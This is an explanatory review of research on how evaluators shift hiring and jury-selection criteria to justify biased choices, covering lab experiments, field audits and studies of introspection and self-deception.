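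Mock trials are closer to the admissions experiment because jurors have to weigh evidence. Dovidio and colleagues describe a 1995 study by Johnson and others in which White participants judged a Black or a White defendant. The defendant's race made no difference when all of the evidence was admissible. Adding damaging evidence that jurors were legally required to disregard made participants more likely to find the Black defendant guilty, but not the White one.

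People with different attitudes may change how they weigh evidence in different ways and still disadvantage the same group. In a 1979 mock trial by Faranda and Gaertner, participants who scored high on authoritarianism, a personality trait associated with prejudice, counted damaging but inadmissible testimony against a Black defendant and ignored it for a White one. Low scorers ignored it for the Black defendant but became less certain of the White defendant's guilt after hearing it, as if they were making up for it. Testing only for harsher treatment of Black defendants would have missed this bias among low scorers.

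Comparisons between more and less prejudiced people need some care because researchers cannot randomly assign prejudice, so the two groups may also differ in politics, upbringing or much else. The labels are also relative. Dovidio and colleagues note that even the college students who score high on these measures are not very prejudiced compared with the general population, so the results may not apply well to people with openly racist views, who don't need an excuse for a biased choice.

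### Removing jurors

Jury selection in American courts provides a good test outside hiring, because the law sometimes requires lawyers to explain their choices. Lawyers can use peremptory challenges to remove a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from using these challenges to remove people because of their race. If a challenge looks suspicious, the lawyer has to offer a race-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Morrison points out in *Negotiating peremptory challenges* that the reason doesn't have to be plausible when the lawyer offers it. If people can easily find acceptable reasons for biased choices, this procedure will catch few of those choices.

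Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, tested this with college students, law students and practicing attorneys. According to Morrison, participants played a prosecutor in a robbery and assault case that relied heavily on DNA evidence. They had one peremptory challenge left to use on one of two potential jurors, one familiar with police misconduct and the other skeptical of statistics. A prosecutor might reasonably worry about either. In half of the design, the man familiar with police misconduct was Black and the other was White, and in the other half their races were reversed.

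| | Removed the juror familiar with police misconduct | Removed the juror skeptical of statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Juror familiar with misconduct is Black, skeptic is White | 77% | 23% |
| Juror familiar with misconduct is White, skeptic is Black | 53% | 47% |

Sommers and Norton tried to make the two jurors equally unattractive to a prosecutor, but participants removed the man who knew about police misconduct about 65 percent of the time on average. The test is still valid because it compares how often participants removed the same man when he was Black and when he was White. They were 24 percentage points more likely to remove each man when he was Black.

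Those figures also give a minimum for the share of participants whose choice depended on race. Some participants would have removed the same man whatever his race, some whichever man was Black, and some whichever man was White. The 24-point gap equals the second group's share minus the third's. So, sampling error aside, at least 24 percent of participants would have removed the Black juror in either version, and more if anyone would have consistently removed the White juror.

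Yet 96 percent of participants gave either the police misconduct or the skepticism about statistics as their most important reason. Even if the other 4 percent all made choices that depended on race, at least 20 percent of participants made such a choice and put a race-neutral reason first.

Their reasons may still have been true. Suppose a participant gives the juror familiar with misconduct 6 points for riskiness and the skeptic 5, then unknowingly adds 2 points to whichever man is Black. If the skeptic is Black, he gets 7 points and the participant removes him. His skepticism was the most important reason, since it contributed 5 of those points, but he would have stayed without the 2 points added for his race. So when a judge asks a lawyer for the main reason, the lawyer could answer honestly and still leave out the deciding factor.

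### Jurors in real courts

Real lawyers want to win their cases, while participants playing a prosecutor have nothing to lose. Morrison cites a study by David Baldus of 317 capital murder trials in Philadelphia between 1981 and 1997, in which prosecutors overwhelmingly removed Black jurors and defense lawyers overwhelmingly removed White ones. Baldus concluded that both sides saw this as a rational way to protect their clients' interests. A lawyer who deliberately removes jurors by race and then invents a reason is lying, and may not have changed any criteria. Court records are therefore poor evidence of what lawyers are thinking, though they are good evidence that race affects who serves on a jury.

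More recent data support the same answer to the first question. In *It's Still about Race*, DeCamp and DeCamp (2020) used records of 2,542 people called for jury service in Mississippi and report that lawyers remain substantially more likely to use peremptory challenges against Black people than against others. The study used propensity score matching, which pairs members of different groups who are similar in other recorded ways. This method can't account for unrecorded differences, such as how confidently someone answered a question, so it's less conclusive than changing only the race on a profile.

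Occasionally a single trial contains enough decisions to compare. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), prosecutors had used peremptory challenges to remove ten of the eleven Black people in the jury pool. As DeCamp and DeCamp explain, a side-by-side reading of the jurors' answers showed that the prosecutors could have objected to White jurors for similar reasons but had kept them. This inconsistency exposed the pattern, whereas one removal would have proved little because a prosecutor can have doubts about anyone. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction.

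An employer filling one vacancy leaves no such record. Even with several finalists, notes usually cover the winner's strengths and the losers' weaknesses, so nobody can check whether the winner had the same weaknesses.

### What the designs measure, and whether the results hold up

The experiments differ in what they record, which affects how well each one supports a claim about hiring criteria.

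| Experiment | What participants did | Evidence about criteria | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreman, Norton and colleagues | Chose one of two finalists | Reasons for the choice | Reasons may simply follow the choice |
| College applicants, Hodson and colleagues | Evaluated applicants with strong, weak or mixed records | Weight given to each part of the record | Prejudice was not randomly assigned |
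| Jurors, Sommers and Norton | Removed one of two jurors | Most important reason for the removal | A true reason may be incomplete |
| Police chief, *Constructed Criteria* | Rated one applicant | Rated importance of each credential | Did not replicate |

The admissions experiment comes closest to measuring a shift in criteria, because it linked a lower evaluation to a change in how participants weighted the same record. The foreman and jury experiments provide stronger evidence of discrimination, since someone is passed over or removed, but weaker evidence that the criteria changed. A better design would have participants choose between two candidates and then judge a series of new ones whose race or gender is unknown. If participants who had just chosen an experienced man also favored experience in the new candidates, their criteria would have changed. If they went back to favoring education,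 they probably cited experience only to justify their choice.

Sample size matters here, as it did in the police chief experiments. An experiment would need only about 60 people in each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a swing as large as 24 percentage points, but about 1,600 in each to have the same chance of detecting a swing of 5 points.

A separate study with a similar task gives the jury result some support. In *The Influence of Racial Bias on Jury Selection*, Abramowitz had 336 participants take the role of a prosecutor. They were slightly more likely to exclude a Black juror than a White one, and they gave race-neutral reasons. A sample of that size would probably have revealed a swing as large as the one found in 2007, so the small difference suggests that the effect is smaller than the original figures imply, or that it depends on the case and the jurors' profiles.

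Abramowitz also found that the effect of race disappeared when participants were warned not to exclude jurors because of it. In the age experiment by Lindner, Graser and Nosek, by contrast, reminders about fairness changed the reasons given by participants who described themselves as objective, but not whom they preferred. The warning may have worked because it named race. But a slight effect can also vanish by chance, so this is weak evidence for relying on warnings in court.

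Norton's later work extended the idea instead of repeating the foreman experiment. Besides the studies of prejudice and diversity, *Bias in jury selection* (Norton, Sommers and Brauner, 2007) examined how people justify prohibited challenges based on gender as well as race. Like the Abramowitz study, these are conceptual replications, which test the same idea with new materials. They make it less likely that the pattern depends on one set of résumés. A direct replication, which repeats the original procedure as closely as possible, is a harder test, because researchers who write new materials have more freedom to adjust them until they get the expected result. The police chief experiment failed a test much closer to a direct replication, and the conceptual replications can't show whether the foreman experiment would pass one.

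If someone reran it today, the result might well be mixed. Male evaluators in the police chief replication slightly favored women, so participants might now choose the female foreman more often than the male one. The studies of out-group favoritism suggest that participants would then cite her education when she had more of it and her experience when she didn't. That result would fit the casuistry hypothesis but not the original finding about men. The hypothesis would be in doubt only if participants chose by gender and then gave the same reasons whichever finalist was the woman, or if they openly said they had chosen by gender.

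## Why do criteria shift, and do evaluators know it?

Psychologists and economists have offered four main explanations for criterion shifting. Evaluators may reason their way to a conclusion they want, act on beliefs about men and women in general, try to look fair to others, or interpret new information in favor of whichever applicant is already ahead. A hiring experiment in Berlin found signs of a shift that general beliefs about men and women can't explain. Researchers haven't settled whether evaluators who shift their criteria fool only others or also themselves.

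### Four explanations

Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people who want to reach a conclusion look for and build beliefs that support it, but succeed only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. An evaluator can usually find one when credentials are mixed, which would explain why Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner found discrimination only in those cases. Kunda also argued that people who want to be accurate rely more on the methods they consider most appropriate, so paying evaluators for good choices should make them shift their criteria less.

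Economists call it statistical discrimination when evaluators act on prior beliefs about men and women and treat gender as evidence about an applicant. Someone who thinks men are better at logic will prefer a man for a logic job even to a woman with identical credentials, without needing to change the criteria. Such beliefs can lead to decisions that look like criterion shifting if the evaluator thinks, for instance, that a law degree reveals more about a man's ability than about a woman's. But reading one man's file shouldn't change how much that evaluator values law degrees in general.

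Chan, Rai and Wang, in *Breaking ties*, tested whether beliefs about performance fully explain biased choices. In May 2024, 451 Americans answered math, verbal and simple effort questions. Some acted as employers and ranked four groups of workers: men and women with and without a college degree. Others only estimated how well each group had done. The researchers kept these roles separate because someone who has just favored men might report a belief that justifies the choice. Most of the people who ranked the groups by performance reported a tie for first place. The employers weren't allowed ties, and they favored female graduates for verbal questions by more than the reported beliefs could explain. Male employers did the same for male graduates in math. Male and female graduates had performed about equally well. These employers had no mixed credentials to reweigh, so bias can decide a choice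 between similar candidates without any change in criteria.

People who are managing their image may keep both their criteria and their preference for men, and change only what they say. If so, we would expect them to discriminate less when a choice would expose their bias, and to stop making excuses when nobody is watching. The age experiment by Lindner, Graser and Nosek fits this explanation, because reminders about fairness changed participants' reasons without changing whom they preferred.

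The last explanation is that people who lean toward one option tend to read the next piece of information in its favor, which can happen without any feelings about gender. A hiring committee that likes the first thing it learns about an applicant may read an ambiguous reference as praise, then decide that whatever else the applicant has is important for the job. Stereotypes can add to this tendency. *How Do Stereotypes Influence Choice?* reports an experiment that gave either a man or a woman an early lead and tracked how participants judged later information about job performance. Participants who strongly associated men with careers, as measured by a timed sorting task called the Implicit Association Test, distorted the information more in a man's favor when he was ahead and less against him when he was behind. These distortions then affected whom they chose. The experiment measured how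 people read credentials, so it supports the same process for hiring criteria only by analogy.

The explanations make different predictions for an evaluator who leans toward men.

| Explanation | If only gender differs | If credentials also differ | If nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | Little bias, for lack of a justification | The man's credentials gain weight | The shift remains |
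| Prior beliefs | The man wins | The man has the same advantage, and general criteria stay put | No change |
| Image before others | Little bias, or a preference for the woman | The man wins, and the stated reasons follow | Open bias, with no need for excuses |
| Distortion toward the leader | Whoever gets ahead early gains | The early leader's credentials gain weight | No change |

These processes can also work together. A belief that men make better police chiefs could lead an evaluator to favor a man, distortion could make his record look better, and a wish to seem fair could determine what the evaluator writes in the file.

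### A preference that only mixed credentials reveal

Cunningham and de Quidt worked out what choices alone can reveal about such motives. They split the value of an applicant into an explicit part, which stays the same whoever the rival is, and an implicit part, whose influence depends on the comparison. With gender as the only implicit preference, the value of applicant x when compared with applicant z is

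u(x, z) = v(x) + g × θ(x, z)

Here v(x) is the explicit value. For a manager who implicitly prefers men, g is 1 for male applicants and −1 for female applicants. The strength of the implicit preference, θ, is smaller when the applicants differ only in gender than when they also differ in other ways. In the full model, every attribute can have its own implicit term.

Suppose a manager is hiring a police chief and each applicant has either a law degree or a long patrol record. The explicit values are 3 for a woman with the degree, 2 for a man with the degree, and 0 for a man with the patrol record. Let θ be 0 when two applicants differ only in gender and 2 when they differ in both gender and credentials.

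| Choice | Values | Who gets the job |
|---|---|---|
| Woman with degree or man with degree | 3 and 2 | Woman with degree |
| Man with degree or man with patrol record | 2 and 0 | Man with degree |
| Man with patrol record or woman with degree | 0 + 2 = 2 and 3 − 2 = 1 | Man with patrol record |

The second row leaves out the gender term because that term adds the same amount for both men. The manager prefers the man with the degree to the man with the patrol record, and prefers the woman when both applicants have degrees. A woman with a degree should therefore easily beat the man with the patrol record, but she loses to him. The manager can explain this by saying that a chief has to know the streets, although that argument didn't help the same man against the man with the degree.

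These three choices don't prove that gender is responsible. The manager may have a hidden fondness for patrol officers that emerges only when gender also differs, which would explain the third choice equally well. The circle of four choices in Cunningham and de Quidt's example of the MBA and the PhD rules this out. To rule it out here, the manager would also have to choose the man with the degree over a woman with the patrol record, even though a hidden fondness for patrol officers would have helped her.

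The model also doesn't require hiring criteria to change. The gender term alone produces the third choice, while the explicit values stay fixed. Researchers have to measure the criteria separately to find out whether the manager has come to value street experience more.

The choices alone can't show whether the manager is following a rule to pick equally qualified women, managing how the choices look, or unconsciously favoring men, but Cunningham and de Quidt explain how the last two could work. Mixed credentials help a manager who cares how the choices look, because an observer then learns less about the manager's attitude to gender. The observer could be a boss or the manager's own future self. A manager who unconsciously favors men has a good feeling about the man without knowing why. When gender is the only difference, this manager can identify the source of the feeling and discount it.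 When the records differ as well, the feeling might be a response to the patrol record, so the manager trusts it. A manager who knowingly follows the rule can make the same choices as one who is unaware of favoring men.

### A hiring experiment in Berlin

In *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination*, Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues (2025) looked for implicit preferences among people with money at stake. According to their 2024 working paper, 80 participants first took a general knowledge quiz, a word search and a logic test. Another 240 participants, mostly students, then acted as employers and made nine hiring choices, each between two of these candidates. The employers could see each candidate's gender and whether the candidate had a certificate for scoring in the top 30 percent on the knowledge quiz or the word search. They earned 6 euros if their first hire had done better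 on the logic test than the other candidate, and could earn another 6 for one of the later choices.

The candidates never learned of these choices and gained nothing from them, so employers had no reason to pick men as a favor. Men and women had done about equally well on the logic test.

Each employer first chose between a man and a woman with different certificates. For about half of the employers, the man had the knowledge certificate and the woman the word certificate, and for the rest the certificates were swapped. Some later choices were between a man and a woman with the same certificate. After each choice, employers could show that they had no real preference by giving up their choice for 10 cents and letting chance decide.

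Employers hired the man 58.0 percent of the time when the certificates differed and 56.8 percent when they were the same. The researchers had expected more bias when the certificates differed, because it would be easier to disguise, but the two rates did not differ significantly. When only one candidate had a certificate, that candidate got the job 75 to 85 percent of the time, with no significant gender bias.

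But averages can hide opposite patterns. Some employers might favor women openly and men covertly, while others do the reverse. The researchers calculated that averages like theirs could occur if nobody discriminated implicitly or if 77 percent of employers did, so they looked at individual employers. About 26 percent favored men when the certificates were the same, and 13 percent, or 31 people, favored women. Of those 31, 20 had chosen the man when the certificates differed.

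Some of the 20 may simply have preferred the certificate the man happened to have. Allowing for this, Barron and colleagues estimate that between 29 and 63 percent of the group discriminated implicitly against women, or 4 to 8 percent of all employers. The evidence that anyone did so falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). A different test, based on circles of three choices, gave a figure of 9.6 percent.

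Even these figures may be too high, because employers chose between candidates with different certificates first, and one who had just hired a man might have picked women afterward for balance. The researchers checked this using the random order of the later choices and concluded that balancing may have played some role. Employers who gave up both choices between equally qualified candidates, and so seemed indifferent to gender, showed no sign of favoring men when the certificates differed. This counts against the idea that people who behave fairly in the open generally discriminate once they have an excuse.

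The experiment also measured employers' criteria by asking them, right after their first choice, how much they would pay to replace a randomly drawn candidate with one who had a particular certificate. They could earn 3 euros if the candidate was in the top half on the logic test, so exaggerating the value of a certificate could cost them money. The table shows the average amounts in cents, calculated from the paper's regression.

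| In the first choice | Price for knowledge certificate | Price for word certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Man had the knowledge certificate | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Man had the word certificate | 42.6 | 52.4 |

When the man had the knowledge certificate, employers valued the two certificates almost equally. When he had the word certificate, they would pay 9.8 cents more for it than for the knowledge certificate. The 9-cent difference is the estimated shift in criteria. Prior beliefs about men and logic can't explain it, because the employers were pricing certificates for candidates of unspecified gender. But chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, nearly 7 percent of the time.

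The shift was largest, at 23 cents, among employers who openly favored men, and it was statistically significant only in that group. This is odd if people shift their criteria to hide a bias, since these employers hid theirs least. They may still have wanted a better reason than gender. People may also come to value whatever their chosen candidate has, whether that candidate is a man or a woman. Since more employers chose men, the men's certificates would then gain value on average.

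### What people can report about their own judgments

An evaluator can give a wrong reason for a choice without trying to fool anyone. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned the position of the stockings, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected them.

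In another experiment they describe, students read the file of a woman who had applied for a job as a counselor at a crisis center. The researchers varied several facts about her, including whether she was attractive, had good academic credentials or had spilled coffee during the interview. The students rated her and then estimated how much each fact had influenced their ratings. Their estimates had little to do with the actual effects, except when they rated her intelligence. People who knew only what kinds of facts the file contained, and had never read it, guessed much the same influences. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their judgments with commonsense theories of what influences anyone, not by observing their own thinking. An evaluator who says he chose a candidate for her experience may be relying on such a theory.

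Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the students couldn't have known the right answer, because each student read only one version of the file and the effect of the spilled coffee was a difference between groups. Smith and Miller also complained that the theory was hard to refute, since Nisbett and Wilson could attribute any correct report to a commonsense theory that happened to be right.

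Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned the stocking experiment in 2014. Shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair unless it seemed worse. In that case, they did choose by apparent quality, and position mattered only because it determined which pair they saw last. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are thinking while they do a task, but are more likely to make mistakes when asked afterward why they did it.

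These objections weaken the claim that people have no insight into their own reasoning, but Smith and Miller's point helps explain how evaluators could be honestly mistaken about why they favor an applicant. In the police chief experiment, each evaluator read about one applicant. Someone who rated education as essential for a male applicant could not observe how they would have rated it for a woman with the same degree. Based on Ericsson and Simon's argument, researchers could ask evaluators to think aloud as they read, which might show whether they value a credential before or after they start to prefer the applicant who has it.

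### When a company stresses merit

If people can't easily see what influences their judgments, they have to look for bias deliberately, and feeling fair may discourage them from looking. Castilla and Benard (2010), in *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations*, tested a related idea in three experiments with 445 participants, most of them business students with work experience. Participants divided a $1,000 bonus pool among three employees of a fictional company. Two of them, Michael and Patricia, had the same performance score of 4 out of 5, and the third had a 3.

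First, participants read a list of company values and marked the ones they agreed with. One version of the list stressed merit, with statements such as "raises and bonuses are based entirely on the performance of the employee." In the first two experiments, the other version stressed that managers decide. In the third, it contained neutral statements about how evaluations work.

| Experiment | Participants | Company stresses merit | Comparison company | Difference |
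|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | Man gets $46 more | Woman gets $52 more | $98 |
| 2 | 115 | Man gets $34 more | Woman gets $47 more | $81 |
| 3 | 101 | Man gets $46 more | Woman gets $2 more | $48 |

Participants consistently gave the man more than the woman when the company stressed merit. It is less certain that the stress on merit caused this. In the first two experiments, more than half of the difference between the companies came from participants favoring the woman when managers had discretion, perhaps because they suspected that her supervisor had underrated her. The third experiment used neutral statements, which made the comparison fairer, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). That experiment was also the smallest, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

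Castilla and Benard suggested two mechanisms but did not test them. Endorsing fair values may make people feel they have already proved they aren't prejudiced, or it may make them feel objective and so more willing to trust their stereotypes. The second idea draws on Uhlmann and Cohen's work on objectivity, which the 2020 replication contradicted. Either mechanism could leave managers unaware of their bias because they stop checking for it. But managers who think everyone sees them as fair may also worry less about getting caught.

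The experiments did not measure hiring criteria, but participants could have found an excuse for favoring one employee. The supervisor's comments criticized one of the two employees for going over budget and the other for taking on too many projects, and random assignment determined which criticism Michael received. A participant who preferred him could decide that his fault was the less serious one. Nobody asked participants how they had weighed the two faults.

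### Self-deception or concealment?

Evaluators who conceal a bias know that gender affected their choice and give another reason. Evaluators who deceive themselves avoid recognizing gender's effect because they wouldn't like what they found. Others may be unaware of the effect, like the shoppers with the stockings, and have no motive for being wrong about their reasons. All three kinds of evaluator could hire the same man and cite his experience.

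To separate concealment from other explanations, researchers could tell a random half of the evaluators that a panel will read their choices and reasons, and promise the others complete privacy. If evaluators shift their criteria only for the panel, they are probably trying to hide their bias from others. Barron and colleagues kept choices anonymous, and employers still seemed to shift their criteria. This makes concealment a less likely explanation, but the employers knew that researchers would see their answers, and the experiment had no comparison group with a larger audience.

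People who have merely invented a reason should drop it when relying on it becomes expensive. The Berlin employers were willing to back their revised criteria with a few cents, which suggests that some of them believed in those criteria. But a few cents is also little to pay for appearing consistent. Barron and colleagues say their experiment can't definitively show that the employers were protecting their image, either to themselves or to others.

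In a more direct test, evaluators would bet on their own consistency. An employer would first choose between a man with experience and a woman with education. Dozens of choices later, the same employer would choose between a woman with that experience and a man with that education. Researchers would then offer money for correctly saying whether the same credential won both times. An employer who knowingly picked the man each time could win the money by admitting that the credential changed. If the employer picked the man twice but sincerely believed that experience decided both choices, they would bet on consistency and lose. Some people would lose because they had forgotten their choices, so the researchers would also need similar pairs in which a harmless detail, such as the applicant's hometown, was swapped instead of gender. Even then, the bet would show only that an employer didn't know,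 not whether the employer had a motive for not knowing. No published hiring experiment appears to have included this test.

Whether evaluators know about their bias matters to employers who want to reduce it. If they don't know, telling them may be enough, but if they are hiding it, the employer needs rules that leave them less room to do so. Barron and colleagues cite research by Alesina and others in which teachers graded less unequally after learning about their own implicit biases. This fits the idea that the teachers hadn't known about them. But the teachers also learned that researchers had measured their biases, which would have given even those who already knew a reason to change.

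## Do real employers shift their criteria?

Field experiments show that real employers discriminate, and a few have found employers demanding experience from one applicant while excusing the lack of it in another. It's harder to show that these employers changed their minds about what the job required. Most field experiments record only who got a callback, and an employer can turn someone away without changing any criteria.

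### The same lack of experience

For *Discrimination in a Low-Wage Labor Market* (2009), Pager, Western and Bonikowski sent young men in 2004 to apply for 340 entry-level jobs in New York City, such as waiting tables, selling clothes and moving furniture. A White, a Black and a Latino tester applied for each job within 24 hours of one another, in random order. The researchers chose testers with similar verbal skills, manner and looks, and gave them equivalent fictitious résumés. Most of the testers had been to college but posed as high school graduates with some experience of low-wage work.

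At 171 of the employers, none of the testers reported a criminal record. At the other 169, the White tester said he had just served 18 months in prison for a drug felony, while the Black and Latino testers had clean records. The table shows how often each tester got a callback or a job offer.

| | White tester | Latino tester | Black tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a criminal record | 31.0% | 25.2% | 15.2% |
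| Only the White tester has a criminal record | 17.2% | 15.4% | 13.0% |

The White testers did twice as well as the Black testers when both had clean records. White testers with a felony conviction did about as well as Black and Latino testers with clean records.

The testers also took notes on what employers told them, which is rare in audit studies. At one Manhattan restaurant, all three applied to be a line cook, though none had worked in a kitchen. The employer offered the Latino and White testers a trial anyway, but told the Black tester that the restaurant wanted only experienced cooks and cut him off when he asked for a chance.

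Another employer complained to all three testers about their lack of sales experience. He was harshest with the White tester, telling him that nothing on his résumé qualified him for the job. Then he offered the job to the White and Latino testers and told the Black tester to come back with a couple of years' experience.

An employer at a moving company wanted someone with moving experience. He turned down the Black tester, who had been a stockperson at a moving truck company, and the Latino tester, who had done similar work for a delivery company. He decided that the White tester's job at a storage company had "a little to do with moving" and asked him to come in the next day.

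Pager and colleagues call this "shifting standards" and counted 11 cases of it, compared with five in which an employer dismissed a Black or Latino tester almost on sight. Employers also steered testers toward jobs other than the ones they had asked about. They offered lower positions to Black testers in nine cases and to a White tester in one, often moving a would-be waiter or salesperson to work out of customers' sight. In six cases, they encouraged a White tester to seek a higher position. One employer wanted to make a White tester the supervisor of a construction company right after hearing that he had no construction experience.

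### What "shifting standards" means here

Psychologists usually use "shifting standards" to mean judging people against others in their own group, as in "good for a woman". Pager and colleagues use the phrase for employers who treat the same qualification or shortcoming as more important for one race than another. The restaurant, for example, required experience from the Black tester but not from the others.

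That is close to criterion shifting, but the phrase covers other kinds of bias too. The moving company kept its requirement but read the White tester's record more generously, so the bias was in how the employer perceived the credentials. The employer with the sales job told all three testers that experience mattered, then ignored his objection for two of them. The requirement itself seemed to change only at the restaurant, and even there, "experienced cooks only" may have been a convenient way to end the conversation.

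Some of these differences could be accidents. A job might open up between two visits, or an employer might be busy when one tester arrives and desperate for staff when the next one does. But accidents should favor each tester about equally often. Among the employers who saw only clean records, 28 responded positively to only the White tester, and one responded positively to only the Black tester. When the White tester had a conviction, the count was 19 to 12, so chance could more easily explain any one of those cases.

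The counts are stronger evidence of discrimination than the notes are of how it happened. At least half of the employers' decisions involved little or no personal contact, so there was no conversation to analyze. The researchers present their categories as a description, not a causal analysis. They also already knew who had succeeded when they chose their examples, which makes it easy to see a double standard in an ambiguous remark. In a stricter test, other people would read the notes with each tester's race and result removed and judge how much experience the employer seemed to require.

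Studying how a hiring committee reaches its decision gives better evidence about its criteria than callbacks do. *When Two Bodies Are (Not) a Problem* (Rivera, 2017) studied committees choosing junior professors at a large research university. The committees considered whether women had partners but seldom discussed the partners of men. They assumed that a woman whose male partner had an academic or other high-status job wouldn't move, and passed over such women when an acceptable man or single woman was available. Willingness to move is a reasonable criterion for hiring a professor, but these committees used it mainly to rule out women. The study covers only one university, however, and the applicants differed in more than gender.

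### Good grades and likable women

Employers may also care about different qualities in men and women. In *The mark of a woman's record*, Quadlin (2018) submitted 2,106 job applications, varying each applicant's gender, college major and grades. Grades made little difference for men. Women did better with moderate grades than with low ones, but high grades gave them no further benefit. Among applicants with high grades, men got nearly twice as many callbacks as women, and about three times as many among math majors.

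To find out why, Quadlin asked 261 hiring managers to evaluate fictional résumés. The managers valued competence and commitment in men but likability in women, according to Women in Academia Report's *Research Finds Good Grades in College Don't Help Women in the Job Market* (2018). They tended to see women with moderate grades as sociable and outgoing, but were more skeptical about the personalities of women with high grades.

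Both managers' perceptions of applicants and the criteria they use affect whom they choose. Suppose a manager rates a woman with moderate grades 6 for competence and 7 for likability, and a woman with high grades 9 for competence and 4 for likability. If the manager gives competence a weight of 0.7 and likability 0.3, the woman with high grades wins by 7.5 to 6.3. If the manager reverses the weights because the applicants are women, she loses by 5.5 to 6.7. Her low likability rating hurts her under either set of weights, but she loses only when likability counts for more.

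This resembles the laboratory finding that evaluators gave more weight to social skills when judging assertive women, but these evaluators hire people for a living. Still, they weren't filling a real job when they took the survey, and we can't tell whether the employers in the audit reasoned the same way. It is also puzzling that good grades hardly helped men, since they should help if employers especially value competence in men. Perhaps employers assume that a male graduate is competent, or don't consider grades a good sign of competence.

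Broadly's *Employers Don't Like to Hire Intelligent Women* reports Quadlin's suggestion that employers may hold high-achieving women of color to an even stricter standard. Her experiments couldn't test this because the applicants' fictional names left their race ambiguous.

### How managers value the same behavior

In performance reviews, managers describe what an employee did and then give a rating, so researchers can compare managers' reasons with their decisions. In *Inside the Black Box of Organizational Life*, Correll, Weisshaar and colleagues (2020) analyzed written reviews and numerical ratings at a Fortune 500 technology company. They found that gender affected both what managers noticed about employees ("viewing") and how much they rewarded it ("valuing"). For example, men described as taking charge got higher ratings, but women described that way didn't get the same benefit.

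We would expect a difference in valuing if managers use different criteria for men and women. The ratings also had real consequences for the employees, unlike a student's opinion of a fictional police chief. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign behavior to employees. A man and a woman whose managers both praise them for taking charge may have done different things. A manager may also settle on a rating first and then choose words to match, as could have happened with the ratings of assertive women's social skills.

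In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Language of Gender Bias in Performance Reviews*, Correll says the bias was larger when managers discussed people's personalities, future potential or exceptional talent. These are hard to measure, so a manager who wants to rate someone highly can justify the rating without misreporting a sales figure or a missed deadline.

### Jobs that leave more to judgment

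If vague criteria leave more room for bias, a solid credential should protect applicants more when employers have less discretion. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*. In 2016 and 2017, they sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates, with randomly assigned names and credentials, to 9,220 American job advertisements. Black men got 5.1 percentage points fewer callbacks than White men for management jobs, but only 1.7 points fewer for office and administrative jobs.

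The researchers estimated how much discretion each occupation leaves to the people hiring:

discretion = B / (B + P)

B measures how much the occupation involves analysis and dealing with people, which are hard to judge from a résumé, and P measures how much routine work it involves, which is easier to check against fixed standards. An occupation with a B of 2 and a P of 1 scores 0.67. The researchers split the advertisements at the median score and compared White men with everyone else, including White women. The table shows how three credentials that increased callbacks overall changed the callback gap between the two groups.

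| Credential | Change in the gap, low-discretion jobs | Change in the gap, high-discretion jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Internship in sales or client work | 4.1 points narrower | 0.1 points wider |
| Programming and data analysis skills | 3.7 points narrower | 0.2 points wider |
| Study abroad | 0.4 points narrower | 0.2 points wider |

The internship and the computer skills narrowed the gap in low-discretion jobs but barely changed it in high-discretion jobs. The original gap in low-discretion jobs was only about 2 points, so taken literally, the estimates put other applicants with these credentials ahead of White men. Braun and colleagues attribute this apparent reversal to sampling error. They suggest that study abroad didn't help because employers read it as a sign of family money rather than skill.

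Because the credentials were assigned at random, we can be fairly confident that they caused the narrower gaps in low-discretion jobs. It's less certain that discretion explains the contrast with other jobs. Occupations also differ in pay, prestige and much else, and the researchers hadn't published an analysis plan in advance. The contrast was statistically significant for the internship, but not for the computer skills on their own. Callback gaps were also smaller in occupations whose advertisements more often mentioned tests, licenses or background checks, but most of the evidence for this comes from a handful of large occupations.

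These results fit a theory in which employers have more trouble judging the ability of applicants who aren't White men, and hard evidence of ability makes up for that. Under criterion shifting, employers with a lot of discretion would instead play down whatever credentials those applicants had. The same credentials would then help White men more, and the gap between a White man and another applicant who both had them would widen, but in high-discretion jobs the gap barely changed.

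This isn't strong evidence against criterion shifting, though. The internship and the computer skills each raised callbacks by only about 1 point on average, while the estimates for high-discretion jobs have margins of error of around 2.5 to 3 points. Even with nearly 37,000 applications, the researchers probably would not have noticed if employers had ignored these credentials in everyone but White men.

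### Why a callback gap isn't enough

A simple audit is even less informative about criteria, because it seldom shows why employers called back fewer Black applicants. The same gap would appear if employers misread Black applicants' résumés, disliked the applicants or gave their weaknesses more weight.

Comparing matched applicants can't reveal criterion shifting, because changing the criteria can't favor either of two identical résumés. Researchers would have to give the applicants different strengths, swap those strengths between men and women, as in the foreman experiment, and see whether education helps men more than women.

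Testing whether employers weight education differently for men and women takes a much larger study than testing for a gap in callbacks. Suppose about 15 percent of applicants get callbacks and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points. They would need around 4,400 applications to detect a gap between men and women, but nearly 18,000 to detect that education is worth 3 points more to men than to women. Even then, they would know only that employers had weighted education differently, not whether the employers had come to believe in those weights or would have mentioned education if asked.

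### How discrimination has changed

Audits are much better at tracking discrimination over time. The meta-analysis by Schaerer, du Plessis, Uhlmann and colleagues combined audits from 1976 to 2020, covering 361,645 applications. Dolan (2024) reports in *Anti-women bias in job application outcomes has declined over time* that, overall, men's odds of getting a callback were 0.91 times those of equally qualified women. Odds are the chance of getting a callback divided by the chance of not getting one, so if 15 percent of women got a callback, about 13.8 percent of men would.

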